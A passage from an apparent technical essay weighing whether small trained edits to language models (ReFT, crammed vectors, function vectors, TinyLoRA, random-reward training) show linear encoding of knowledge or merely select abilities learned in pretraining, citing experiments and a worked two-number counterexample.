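Fort also tried replacing input tokens in the smallest Pythia model. Controlling each output token took about eight replaced tokens, so the attack was far weaker per token than an attack on vectors was per vector. But a token carries far fewer bits than a vector, and the strength of the two attacks per bit of input was within a factor of two. The degree of control therefore seems to depend mostly on how many bits the optimiser can set.

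In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one vector in front of a text and optimised the vector until the frozen model could predict that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The method also worked on Mamba models, which are not transformers.

Their test counted 99% accuracy as success and gave the model the correct text so far at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B generate 1,568 tokens from the vector alone, and accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40% because an early mistake led to errors in the text after it. They then trained vectors by adding one token at a time and requiring perfect reproduction at each stage. These vectors still held 1,438 tokens on average, so the original claim about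 capacity was roughly right.

The results for random material can be put on a common scale:

| Experiment | Model | Trained numbers | Random tokens reproduced | Bits | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReFT*, sequence | LLaMA-7B | 4,097 | 128 | 1,916 | 0.47 |
| *ReFT*, codebook | LLaMA-13B | 5,121 | 256 | 3,831 | 0.75 |
| Fort | Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 2,005 | 0.98 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 792 | 4,541 | 1.11 |

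The bit counts for *ReFT* and Fort assume uniform draws, while Kuratov's group measured theirs. The experiments also define success differently, so the ranking means little. But across models of different sizes, with vectors in different places, each trained number yields roughly half a bit to one bit of arbitrary output. That is a small part of what each number could hold in principle (16 bits at the precision Fort used), but more than enough to steer a model.

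### How much of this depends on pretraining

Defenders of the encoding view can reply that if an edit could force any output regardless of what the model had learned, random tokens should be as easy to produce as *Alice*. LLaMA-7B reproduced 2,048 tokens of the book but at most 128 random ones. Wu and colleagues suggested that the model may have memorized the book during pretraining, and that familiar word forms also help.

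However, counting tokens is misleading here, because predictable text needs less information. If the model already gives the next word a probability of one half, the vector has to supply only one bit to make that word certain. A random token needs about 15 bits. The same number of bits can therefore encode many more tokens of English than random tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues measured that work directly by taking the number of bits needed to encode a text under the model's own predictions and subtracting the number still needed once the model had the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector supplied 4,866 bits for passages from old books, 4,769 for fan fiction posted after October 2024 and 4,541 for random words. The fan fiction was too recent to be in the training data, yet it was about as easy to store as the books. The Pythia models were an exception, because their vectors supplied more bits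 for random words than for books, but this counts against the reply.

This accounts for much of the drop from book to random text, though perhaps not all of it. If an edit in LLaMA-7B can supply at most 1,916 bits, it can produce 2,048 tokens of *Alice* only if the model's uncertainty averages less than one bit per token. For the books in Kuratov's experiment, the figure is roughly three bits per token (4,866 divided by 1,568). So either *Alice* was unusually predictable for LLaMA-7B, which is plausible for such a famous book, or the random-token test understated what the edit can hold. *ReFT* doesn't report the model's uncertainty about the book without the edit, which would help to settle this.

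Pretraining has a clearer effect on how well the network can use a vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B take input vectors of the same size, but on random words one vector supplied 1,108 bits in the Pythia model and 2,265 in the Llama model. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors but did no better than Pythia-1.4B.

A vector of fixed length also usually does more when more layers can work on it. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, briefly retrained them to repair the damage, and measured how much text one vector could hold. In Qwen3-8B, capacity rose from 119 tokens with one layer to 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for the full 36-layer model. SmolLM2-1.7B was an exception, holding 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24, although they describe the rise with depth as monotonic.

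How the model can use the vector also matters. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) had frozen models generate a whole text in a single pass, without feeding each token back in. The models produced no more than one token from one trained vector, but hundreds from two vectors in a suitable arrangement.

The simplest version of the optimisation view, that a few thousand trainable numbers can do almost anything, leaves out the role of the network that turns those numbers into text. None of these comparisons includes an untrained network, which would be the cleanest way to test how much depth and non-linearity achieve without pretraining. The evidence does support the claim that one vector can make a well-trained model produce thousands of bits of output unrelated to any concept it learned.

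### Prompts that solve one task and read as another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, come closer to LoReFT's situation because they studied prompts that solve tasks rather than memorize noise. These continuous prompts are trained vectors placed next to the input of a frozen model, much like Kuratov's but trained on a whole dataset instead of one text. People sometimes interpret such a prompt by replacing each vector with the word whose own vector is nearest. Khashabi's group asked whether those words have anything to do with what the prompt does.

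They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, including movie-review sentiment and news topics. The loss had two parts:

task loss + γ × distance to a chosen text

The chosen texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a pretraining corpus. With γ = 0.01, the trained prompts usually matched the chosen text almost word for word, and test accuracy was lower than with unrestricted prompts by about 2% or less. On one sentiment task, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. One prompt read as a line of code for limiting a number to a range, and it classified movie sentiment on a five-level scale about as well as an unrestricted prompt.

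Making the prompt read as a correct description of the task didn't reduce the loss of accuracy, which averaged 1.6% with true descriptions and 1.5% with irrelevant text. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On the sentiment task, accuracy fell by 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and at four tokens their word overlap with the chosen text stayed below 60%.

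Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, so optimisation can search a whole region around any text. They add that small movements within that region can have large effects on the output because every layer of the network processes the prompt. This explanation applies the optimisation view's argument to real tasks and test data.

The experiment doesn't directly refute the encoding view, though. Nearest-word translation is only one way of reading a vector, and the experiment shows that it is unreliable. The model might still represent sentiment along a clean direction in its middle layers, and these oddly worded prompts might work by pushing states along that direction. But we can't infer how the model interprets a successful prompt from where the prompt lies.

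Crammed vectors are no easier to interpret. Kuratov and colleagues trained many vectors for the same 64-token passage from different random starting points. All reproduced the passage perfectly, but they were often about as far from each other as from vectors for other passages. Vectors on the straight line between two solutions reproduced the passage with errors.

A vector that can reproduce a text also does not necessarily help the model use it. When Tarasov and colleagues put a crammed vector before HellaSwag questions and kept the original text available to the model, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 40.8%. On MMLU, a broad exam that the model had to answer in writing, accuracy fell to almost zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. They call this brittle steering, meaning that the vector makes the model produce the right words but disrupts what it would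 otherwise do with them.

There is some evidence that the solutions aren't entirely arbitrary. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that vectors for different continuations of the same context were closer together than vectors for unrelated texts. Bondarenko (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, tried to give such vectors more meaning during training. Pulling each one towards a meaningful reference vector sharply reduced accuracy, but requiring only that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors did not reduce it. It seems that meaningful solutions exist among the many that work, but that the ordinary loss does little to steer gradient descent towards them.

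### From memorizing to answering new questions

The previous section's best argument for the encoding view was that LoReFT applies one small, constrained edit to every prompt, which should work only if the prompts share some structure. The codebook test weakens this argument. One edit, smaller than any in the LoReFT benchmarks on the same model, produced the right answers to 256 prompts even though no structure linked the prompts to their answers.

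The parameter count of LoReFT's full commonsense edits also seems too high to rule out memorization of the training answers. At 0.75 bits per parameter, the 2.1 million parameters LoReFT trains for LLaMA-7B would hold about 1.6 million bits. The training set has about 170,000 multiple-choice questions, and each answer carries roughly two bits or less, so the answers total about 340,000 bits at most. This extrapolation is rough because edits at successive layers may interfere with each other.

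Memorising the training examples wouldn't have produced LoReFT's scores, however, because the benchmarks use new questions. In the codebook test, no edit could do better than chance on a 257th pair, since its token is random. Tarasov and colleagues trained one 256-dimensional subspace on 50 texts together, with separate coordinates for each text, and it held an average of 742 tokens per text. When they froze that subspace and trained only the coordinates for 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7, so the subspace had fitted its training texts but barely generalised to others.

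It therefore helps to split the disputed probability in two:

P(S | not L) = P(fits the training data | not L) × P(works on new questions | fits, not L)

The memorization experiments put the first factor close to 1. They say almost nothing about the second. Someone who thinks that the second factor is 0.3 can accept every result about *Alice*, codebooks and crammed vectors, and still regard LoReFT's success as fairly good evidence for linear encoding. (Training the same edit on the same questions with arbitrary labels, as in a control task, would show how much of a score comes from fitting alone.)

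*Prompt Waywardness* bears on the second factor because its prompts worked on new examples. Ordinary LoRA also generalises well on many of the same benchmarks, without editing a chosen subspace of the hidden state. Both results suggest that generalisation is not hard to get from a pretrained model, and that 0.3 may be too low.

Gradient descent can't be the whole reason that an edit fitted to one set of questions helps with another. The edit can help with both only if the frozen model processes them in a similar way, for instance by treating "a superb film" much like "a great movie". That similarity has to come from pretraining. It could be a shared linear direction or a more complicated pattern that the later layers can already use.

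## The view that a small edit selects what the model can already do

When an edit trained on one set of questions also works on others, the model may be applying an ability it gained in pretraining. Web text contains film reviews with star ratings and exam questions with answers, so a pretrained model may be able to judge a review or choose the right answer even if an ordinary prompt doesn't get it to do so. On this view, the edit selects one of the model's existing abilities, or makes the model answer in the form the test accepts.

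Selecting one of 1,024 abilities takes only log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, and the memorization tests showed that a single trained vector can supply thousands of bits.

On both the selection view and the encoding view, the model's ability comes from pretraining, but on the selection view an edit's success is much weaker evidence about how models hold information. Suppose an edit makes a model respond to the name of a country with its capital. The edit could work equally well whether the model holds the capitals along clean directions or in a complicated pattern spread over many layers, as long as the later layers can retrieve them. Its success might show how the model represents which task to do, but not how it represents France or Paris.

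Unlike the optimisation view, the selection view predicts that a very small edit will fail if the model lacks the ability, however well gradient descent searches. Larger edits can also teach a model new associations, as the codebook test showed, so for each result we have to ask how much of the score came from selection.

### Task vectors

Language models form something like these switches without any fine-tuning. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will often answer "Yellow", although nobody has named the task or changed the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses the examples into a single vector:

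1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L.
2. They ran it on a new query alone, such as "Corn →", and replaced the hidden state at the arrow after layer L with the saved one.
3. The remaining layers then produced an answer.

The saved state contains nothing about corn, and the second run contains no examples, so the information about the task must come from the vector. This method, called whole-state patching, copies an entire hidden state from one run into another and involves no training. Hendel and colleagues tuned only the layer L, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model.

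The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, on seven models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the vector inserted, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector could also override the examples in a prompt. When those examples showed the last item of a list being returned, but the vector came from prompts about returning the first, the model returned the first item 78% of the time.

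These vectors didn't come from gradient descent, so the optimisation view can't explain why they work. But they are only weak evidence for the encoding view, because the experiment replaces the entire hidden state and would succeed whatever form the task information took.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task information more precisely, to individual attention heads, whose outputs add up to a layer's attention output. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token of prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted one head's average at a time to measure how much it raised the probability of the right answer.

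In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they picked the ten heads with the largest effect across all tasks. The sum of those heads' averages for one task is its function vector. To use it, they added it to the hidden state of the last token about a third of the way through the network. These are the average accuracies on six tasks:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
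|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The group counted only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples. The percentages therefore measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers, and they can't show a vector giving a model an ability it lacked.

Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "The word 'x', means", the antonym vector raised the share of GPT-J's continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. The English–French vector sometimes made GPT-J go on to translate the rest of the sentence, although the examples used to build the vector covered only single words.

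A function vector can't contain the answers to a task like antonyms. If adding a vector v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then adding it twice would give back the original word, so 2v = 0 and v = 0. Later layers must therefore find the antonym, and the vector only triggers that computation. This explains why the vectors nearly stopped working when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, with little computation left to trigger.

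The group tested whether the vectors just make certain kinds of words more likely. They decoded each vector into word probabilities, then trained a new vector to match the probabilities of the top 100 words. On capitalization, the original vector scored 70.5% and the new vector 5.7%. On capital cities, the scores were 83.2% and 58.1%, so a preference for names of capitals may explain much of that vector's effect.

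### Where the vectors fail

Function vectors are unreliable even on some tasks the model does well when given examples. GPT-J's vector for the past tense recovered only 19.7% of answers on prompts without examples. When the task was to give the past tense of the last verb in a list, accuracy was 89% with ten examples and 18% with the function vector.

Later experiments found similar gaps in newer models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a score of 92% for the English–Spanish vector in a Mistral base model but 6% for the capitalization vector. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 models on prompts without examples. It also found that function vectors, in models where they work, are usually active only at the colon before each answer, which suggests that the model does not keep the task in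 a fixed form throughout the prompt.

A model may also have several representations that can each trigger the same task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared function vectors from written instructions with those from examples, and did not find a representation common to both kinds of prompt. Other methods might still find one.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for some of the failures. They argue that an inserted task vector works like a single example, made by blending the examples in the original prompt. In the simplified transformer they analysed, an example with input x₁ and output y₁ leads to this prediction for a new input x, up to scale:

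y₁(x₁ · x)

The prediction is always a multiple of y₁, so one example can't specify a mapping whose outputs point in different directions. Dong and colleagues predicted from this that task vectors would fail on certain one-to-one mappings, and they confirmed the failure in real language models.

A real model does better than the formula on capital cities because its weights already contain the pairs. One example can be enough to identify the task, although it couldn't teach the capitals to a model that didn't know them. So the limit this correction places on task vectors fits the selection view.

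### Thirteen trained parameters

Some fine-tuning results involve such small edits that teaching seems implausible. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* introduces TinyLoRA, which changes weights instead of hidden states. It first splits each weight matrix W into ranked directions by singular value decomposition and keeps the top two. Multiplying the retained matrices U, Σ and V gives the part of W along those directions. The update is

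W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where each P is a fixed random two-by-two matrix, and only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trainable. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers, which reduces the total to as few as one.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes.

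So few bits can't store the answers to the 7,500 training problems. A standard result in learning theory makes this precise. If everything except a k-bit edit is fixed before training on n randomly drawn problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on the training problems exceeds accuracy on new ones of the same kind by at most

√[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For k = 208, n = 7,500 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.10, or ten percentage points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive more sophisticated guarantees of this type. For LoReFT's 2.1 million parameters on the commonsense questions, the same formula gives no guarantee because the limit is above 100%.

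The TinyLoRA paper suggests that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Its other results mostly fit this view. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come close to the full fine-tuning score, as we would expect if they have more abilities for a small edit to select. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and improved very little with fewer than five trained parameters.

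Part of the 15-point gain on GSM8K may come from the model adapting to details of the test, such as the prompt or the rules for extracting an answer. The paper reports a score of 76% for the untrained model in one comparison and 88.2% in another, where it takes the baseline from earlier research and trains on harder problems. The model is the same in both cases, so the 12-point difference must come from how the researchers ran the test. In the second comparison, training 13 parameters raised the score only to 91.8%.

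Harder tests left more room for improvement. Training 13 parameters raised the average over GSM8K and five other mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2, so training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

These results don't transfer directly to LoReFT, because Wu and colleagues used supervised training on written answers. With supervised training, TinyLoRA reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. The TinyLoRA paper's hypothesis is that an edit trained on written solutions has to fit every word, including wording irrelevant to the answer, while reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit per attempt, whether the answer was right.

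### One trained vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, came closer to ReFT. They trained one constant vector for each layer by reinforcement learning and added it to the residual stream. The number of trained parameters is the number of layers times the size of the hidden state, which is 28 × 1,536 for the smaller models below and 32 × 4,096 for the larger ones. These are the accuracies after training and testing on GSM8K:

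| Model | Parameters trained | Untrained | Vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43,008 | 0.63 | 73.84 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43,008 | 29.26 | 79.89 | 86.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 1.08 | 70.36 | 76.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 131,072 | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 |

The jumps from around 1% to over 70% overstate how much the models improved at mathematics, because an answer counted as correct only if the model put it inside a LaTeX box. A base model that solved a problem but wrote the answer in plain text would score zero. In *PreFT*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.79 on GSM8K before training, so a score of 1.08 clearly understates what it could do. Learning to use the box is a rather trivial kind of selection. The instruction-tuned Llama model, which started at 66.03, gives a better idea of how much the vectors helped with the mathematics.

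Vectors trained on GSM8K also worked on the harder problems in the MATH benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.81 on MATH with these vectors and 22.05 with vectors trained on MATH. This suggests that training encouraged a general habit, such as working step by step and boxing the answer, and taught little that was specific to either set of problems.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills already in the model. But their conclusion relies on a working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, which is close to what they set out to prove. The memorization tests show that this assumption is too strong, since a trained vector can also make a model reproduce random words.

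### Gains from random rewards

Training may bring out an ability that a model already has, even when the training signal contains no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of that gain.

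Surprisingly, random rewards have a consistent effect. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* traces the gain to a limit in GRPO called clipping, which stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1 + ε times its old value. If ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.1 hits the limit at 0.12. The limit for a token with probability 0.9 would be 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore blocks more of the increases for unlikely tokens, so training with random rewards strengthens what the model already tends to do.

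In Qwen2.5-Math models, one such tendency is to reason by writing program code, which correlates with correct answers. The effect depends heavily on the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) notes that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model improved at mathematics mainly by switching from code to ordinary language. In the paper's own logic-puzzle experiments, unreliable rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of puzzle.

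Other researchers dispute what the training brings out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 saw benchmark problems in pretraining, and finds that only correct rewards give steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random or wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The paper notes that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorized test problems.

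All these accounts involve selection, but they differ on whether the selected behavior is reasoning, a habit of writing code or recall of a leaked answer. We can't determine which from a higher benchmark score.

Random rewards are also an unreliable way to bring out an ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used correct and random rewards to train checkpoints from different stages of a model's pretraining. At the earliest checkpoint listed, after 5 billion tokens, neither kind of reward changed the score in any run, as the selection view predicts for a model with no relevant ability yet. At the 11 later checkpoints, correct rewards raised the score every time, while random rewards raised it in 28 of 88 runs and lowered it in 59. These later results suggest that the large gain in Qwen2.5-Math is unusual.

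The 13-parameter result needs a random-reward comparison because its strongest scores also come from Qwen models. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* compares TinyLoRA with full fine-tuning and larger LoRA updates, all trained on correct answers. If training 13 parameters on random rewards produced almost the same gain, the edit would be adding very little knowledge of mathematics. Training Sinii's vectors with a reward for any boxed answer, right or wrong, would help measure how much of their gain comes from putting the answer in a box.

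Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reports that a deliberately irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed claims about reinforcement learning for reasoning, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

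### Did LoReFT select or teach?

LoReFT's results roughly fit the selection view. It did well on multiple-choice questions, where the model may already know the answer and only need to give it in the right form, and on instruction-following, where style matters a lot. It did badly on long arithmetic, where LLaMA-7B may have had less ability for the edit to select.

The instruction-following results fit this view especially well. Halving the number of trained parameters lowered the win rate only from 85.60 to 84.12. With 1,000 examples and 18 minutes of training, LoReFT also beat Llama-2 Chat 7B, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, by 81.91 to 71.40. Such brief training seems more likely to have changed how the model writes than to have taught it much about the world.

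However, the weak arithmetic scores also fit the explanation in *ReFT* that an edit to the prompt loses influence over long answers. The better arithmetic scores in *PreFT* don't show which explanation is right, because its newer model probably had more mathematical ability to bring out.

In the 2024 ablation, edits that depended on the hidden state did better than constant edits. This counts against the simplest version of the selection view, because a constant edit should have been enough if the model only needed a signal to do arithmetic. Sinii's constant vectors came much closer to matching full fine-tuning, though with different models and reinforcement learning.

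A more basic problem is that the main results in *ReFT* don't include the untuned model, either with or without worked examples in its prompt. The commonsense table compares LoReFT with other training methods and with ChatGPT. LLaMA-7B with LoReFT averages 80.2% across the eight tests, far above the 35% or so expected from guessing, but we can't tell from these results how much of that the model could already do.

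With those baselines, the total gain would split into two parts:

LoReFT − no examples = (examples − no examples) + (LoReFT − examples)

Suppose LLaMA-7B scored 45% when given only the question and 70% when also given a few worked examples. Then 25 points of LoReFT's 35-point gain would have been available without training, and at most about 10 would need another explanation. If it scored only 50% with examples, selection would look like a much weaker explanation. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) already uses this kind of comparison, counting a task vector as successfully formed only if it beats the model without examples and comes close to the model with them.

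A higher score with LoReFT than with prompting would not prove that LoReFT taught the model something, because examples in a prompt don't always bring out everything a model can do. Todd and colleagues built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by adding and subtracting the vectors for simpler tasks. GPT-J scored 60% with this vector and 32% with ten examples, and nobody had trained either the model or the vector on the task.

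## Does a linear edit show a linear encoding?

Whether LoReFT selects an ability or teaches one, the edit itself has a very simple form. Multiplying out its formula gives

h′ = (I − RᵀR + RᵀW)h + Rᵀb

where h′ is the edited state and I is the identity matrix. Each edit multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. (Strictly speaking this makes it affine, but most people just say linear.) If such a simple operation can adapt a model to a task, it is tempting to infer that the model holds the relevant information in an equally simple form. But this runs together four different claims:

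1. The edit is a linear function of the hidden state.
2. A linear probe can read the property that matters for the task, such as the sentiment of a review, from the hidden state.
3. The model's later layers get the property from a fixed direction, so moving a state along that direction always changes the property in the same way.
4. Everything that the task needs from the hidden state lies in the subspace that the edit rewrites.

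LoReFT's formula makes the edit linear for any model, so the edit's linearity isn't a finding. The other three claims are about the model, and all of them can be false even when a linear edit controls the property perfectly.

### A counterexample with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, h₁ and h₂, which vary independently and symmetrically around zero. The later layers multiply them and answer "yes" if the product is positive and "no" if it is negative.

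A linear probe predicts the answer poorly here, even though the two entries determine it completely. The states h and −h always have the same answer, because the two minus signs cancel, but a probe's weights shift their scores in opposite directions. With enough data, logistic regression (the usual kind of probe) therefore learns weights of zero and can only guess. Placing the threshold by hand can do a little better. If both entries follow a standard normal distribution, answering "yes" whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds about 0.95 is right 62.5% of the time.

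A rank-1 LoReFT edit with R = (1, 0) and a bias of zero can overwrite only h₁, which it replaces with Wh. With W = (−1, 0), the edit replaces h₁ with −h₁ and flips every answer. With W = (0, 1), it replaces h₁ with h₂. The product is then h₂ squared, so the answer is "yes" whenever h₂ isn't zero.

| Hidden state | Original answer | With W = (−1, 0) | With W = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | yes | (−2, 3), no | (3, 3), yes |
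| (2, −3) | no | (−2, −3), yes | (−3, −3), yes |
| (−1, 3) | no | (1, 3), yes | (3, 3), yes |
| (−1, −3) | yes | (1, −3), no | (−3, −3), yes |

So an edit with five trained numbers completely controls a property that a standard linear probe can't detect. The later layers don't get the answer from a fixed direction either, since raising h₁ favors "yes" when h₂ is positive and "no" when h₂ is negative. The edit rewrites a subspace that contains only h₁, and h₁ alone doesn't predict the answer.

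Even steering with a fixed vector can succeed without a linear encoding. If both entries always lie between −1 and 1, adding (2, 2) makes both of them positive, so every answer becomes "yes".

An interchange intervention is less likely to mislead in this case. If we swap in h₁ from a source input and leave the base's h₂ unchanged, the result matches the source's answer only half the time. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) raises this to two-thirds for normally distributed entries. LoReFT does better because what it writes into h₁ can depend on h₂ through W.

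A defender of the encoding view can fairly reply that the signs of h₁ and h₂ are each encoded linearly, and the model just hasn't multiplied them yet. Something like this seems to happen in the Othello model from the discussion of what "linear" can mean. A piece is black if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and that player is black, or if neither is true. Color is therefore a product of two signs, and linear probes read it badly, although they read ownership almost perfectly. An edit that reversed ownership would reverse color too. The counterexample is thus compatible with plenty of linear structure in the hidden state, but it shows that controlling a property with a linear edit doesn't establish that the model encodes that property linearly. A benchmark score doesn't help identify which property the model might encode linearly instead.

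### Matching any network to any algorithm

The same gap between control and encoding appears in the interpretability method that LoReFT came from. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) asks how much distributed alignment search (DAS) would find if it could look for variables in any form. It describes the search using an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a hidden state into another list of numbers of the same length. The experimenter applies φ to the base and source states, copies some numbers from the source's list into the base's, and uses the inverse of φ to turn the mixed list back into a hidden state. In ordinary DAS, φ is an orthogonal matrix, so it only rotates or reflects the space.

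Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be written in a list, even an infinite one. This holds for text.
- The network never gives two different inputs the same hidden state.
- At every layer, there is some hidden state that would lead to each possible answer.
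- The network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one number to spare at each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers on the task.

The proof builds φ as, in effect, a lookup table. There are more real numbers than possible inputs, so a single number can identify the entire input. After a swap, the mixed list identifies both the base and the source. The inverse of φ can then send each mixed list to a hidden state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. Every answer has infinitely many such states, so each list can have its own. The construction does not depend on how the network solves the task.

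A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from data, so the group also trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. One task was indirect object identification, where the model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

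The non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models were untrained, so they couldn't do the task and didn't meet the last of the theorem's assumptions. A perfect score therefore can't show that they implement the algorithm.

The map could be simpler after training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. This suggests that training puts the variable into a simpler form, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that later layers in a trained model respond more usefully to the edits a simple map can make.

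Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a model encodes non-linearly, but there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in more powerful maps.

### The results for linear maps

The theorem doesn't apply directly to LoReFT, because its individual edits are linear, and linear maps were much less likely to find structure that the model lacked. On the name task, they came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a linear map may partly learn the task.

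A smaller experiment is more informative because the researchers knew in advance how each network computed its answer. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors are equal. This is equivalent to "B and (A or C)", so a network could use either formula. The researchers trained one small network to use the intermediate steps of the first formula and another to use those of the second, then tested both formulas on each network.

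At the layer where the steps had been placed, linear maps scored about 1 for the formula the network used. The wrong formula scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. So linear maps could distinguish the right formula from the wrong one, but 0.75 for the wrong one is still well above the 0.5 or so expected from swaps that do nothing. Anyone who tested only one formula could easily have overinterpreted the result.

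One response to the dilemma is therefore that restricting the method to linear maps saves it. Sutter and colleagues largely accept this. They note that the proof doesn't hold for linear maps, and advise using them when there is reason to think that the feature has a linear form. This is sensible advice for locating a variable, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether models encode things linearly in the first place, because using a linear map already assumes that they do. The group says that its results incline it towards the linear hypothesis, but that it can't formally justify this.

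Restricting the search to linear maps also has an empirical defense. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable in a non-linear form. If that is still true, the restriction may miss very little in practice. However, the absence of examples is weaker evidence when most searches have used linear tools.

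Testing for generalisation is another possible safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the non-linear map failed on the random network. It still scored perfectly on the trained network, and the linear map scored fairly well there. The non-linear map's earlier success on the random network had apparently depended on seeing the same names in training, much as the codebook edit had memorised 256 arbitrary pairs.

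LoReFT passes a test of this kind, since its benchmarks use new questions. But linearity constrains LoReFT less than it constrains DAS. Each edit in the commonsense experiments is linear, but the model's non-linear layers lie between the edits, so the edits at all 32 layers together can apply a complicated non-linear function to the state at the first layer. Editing a single layer would be a much cleaner test.

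### Joining two unrelated directions

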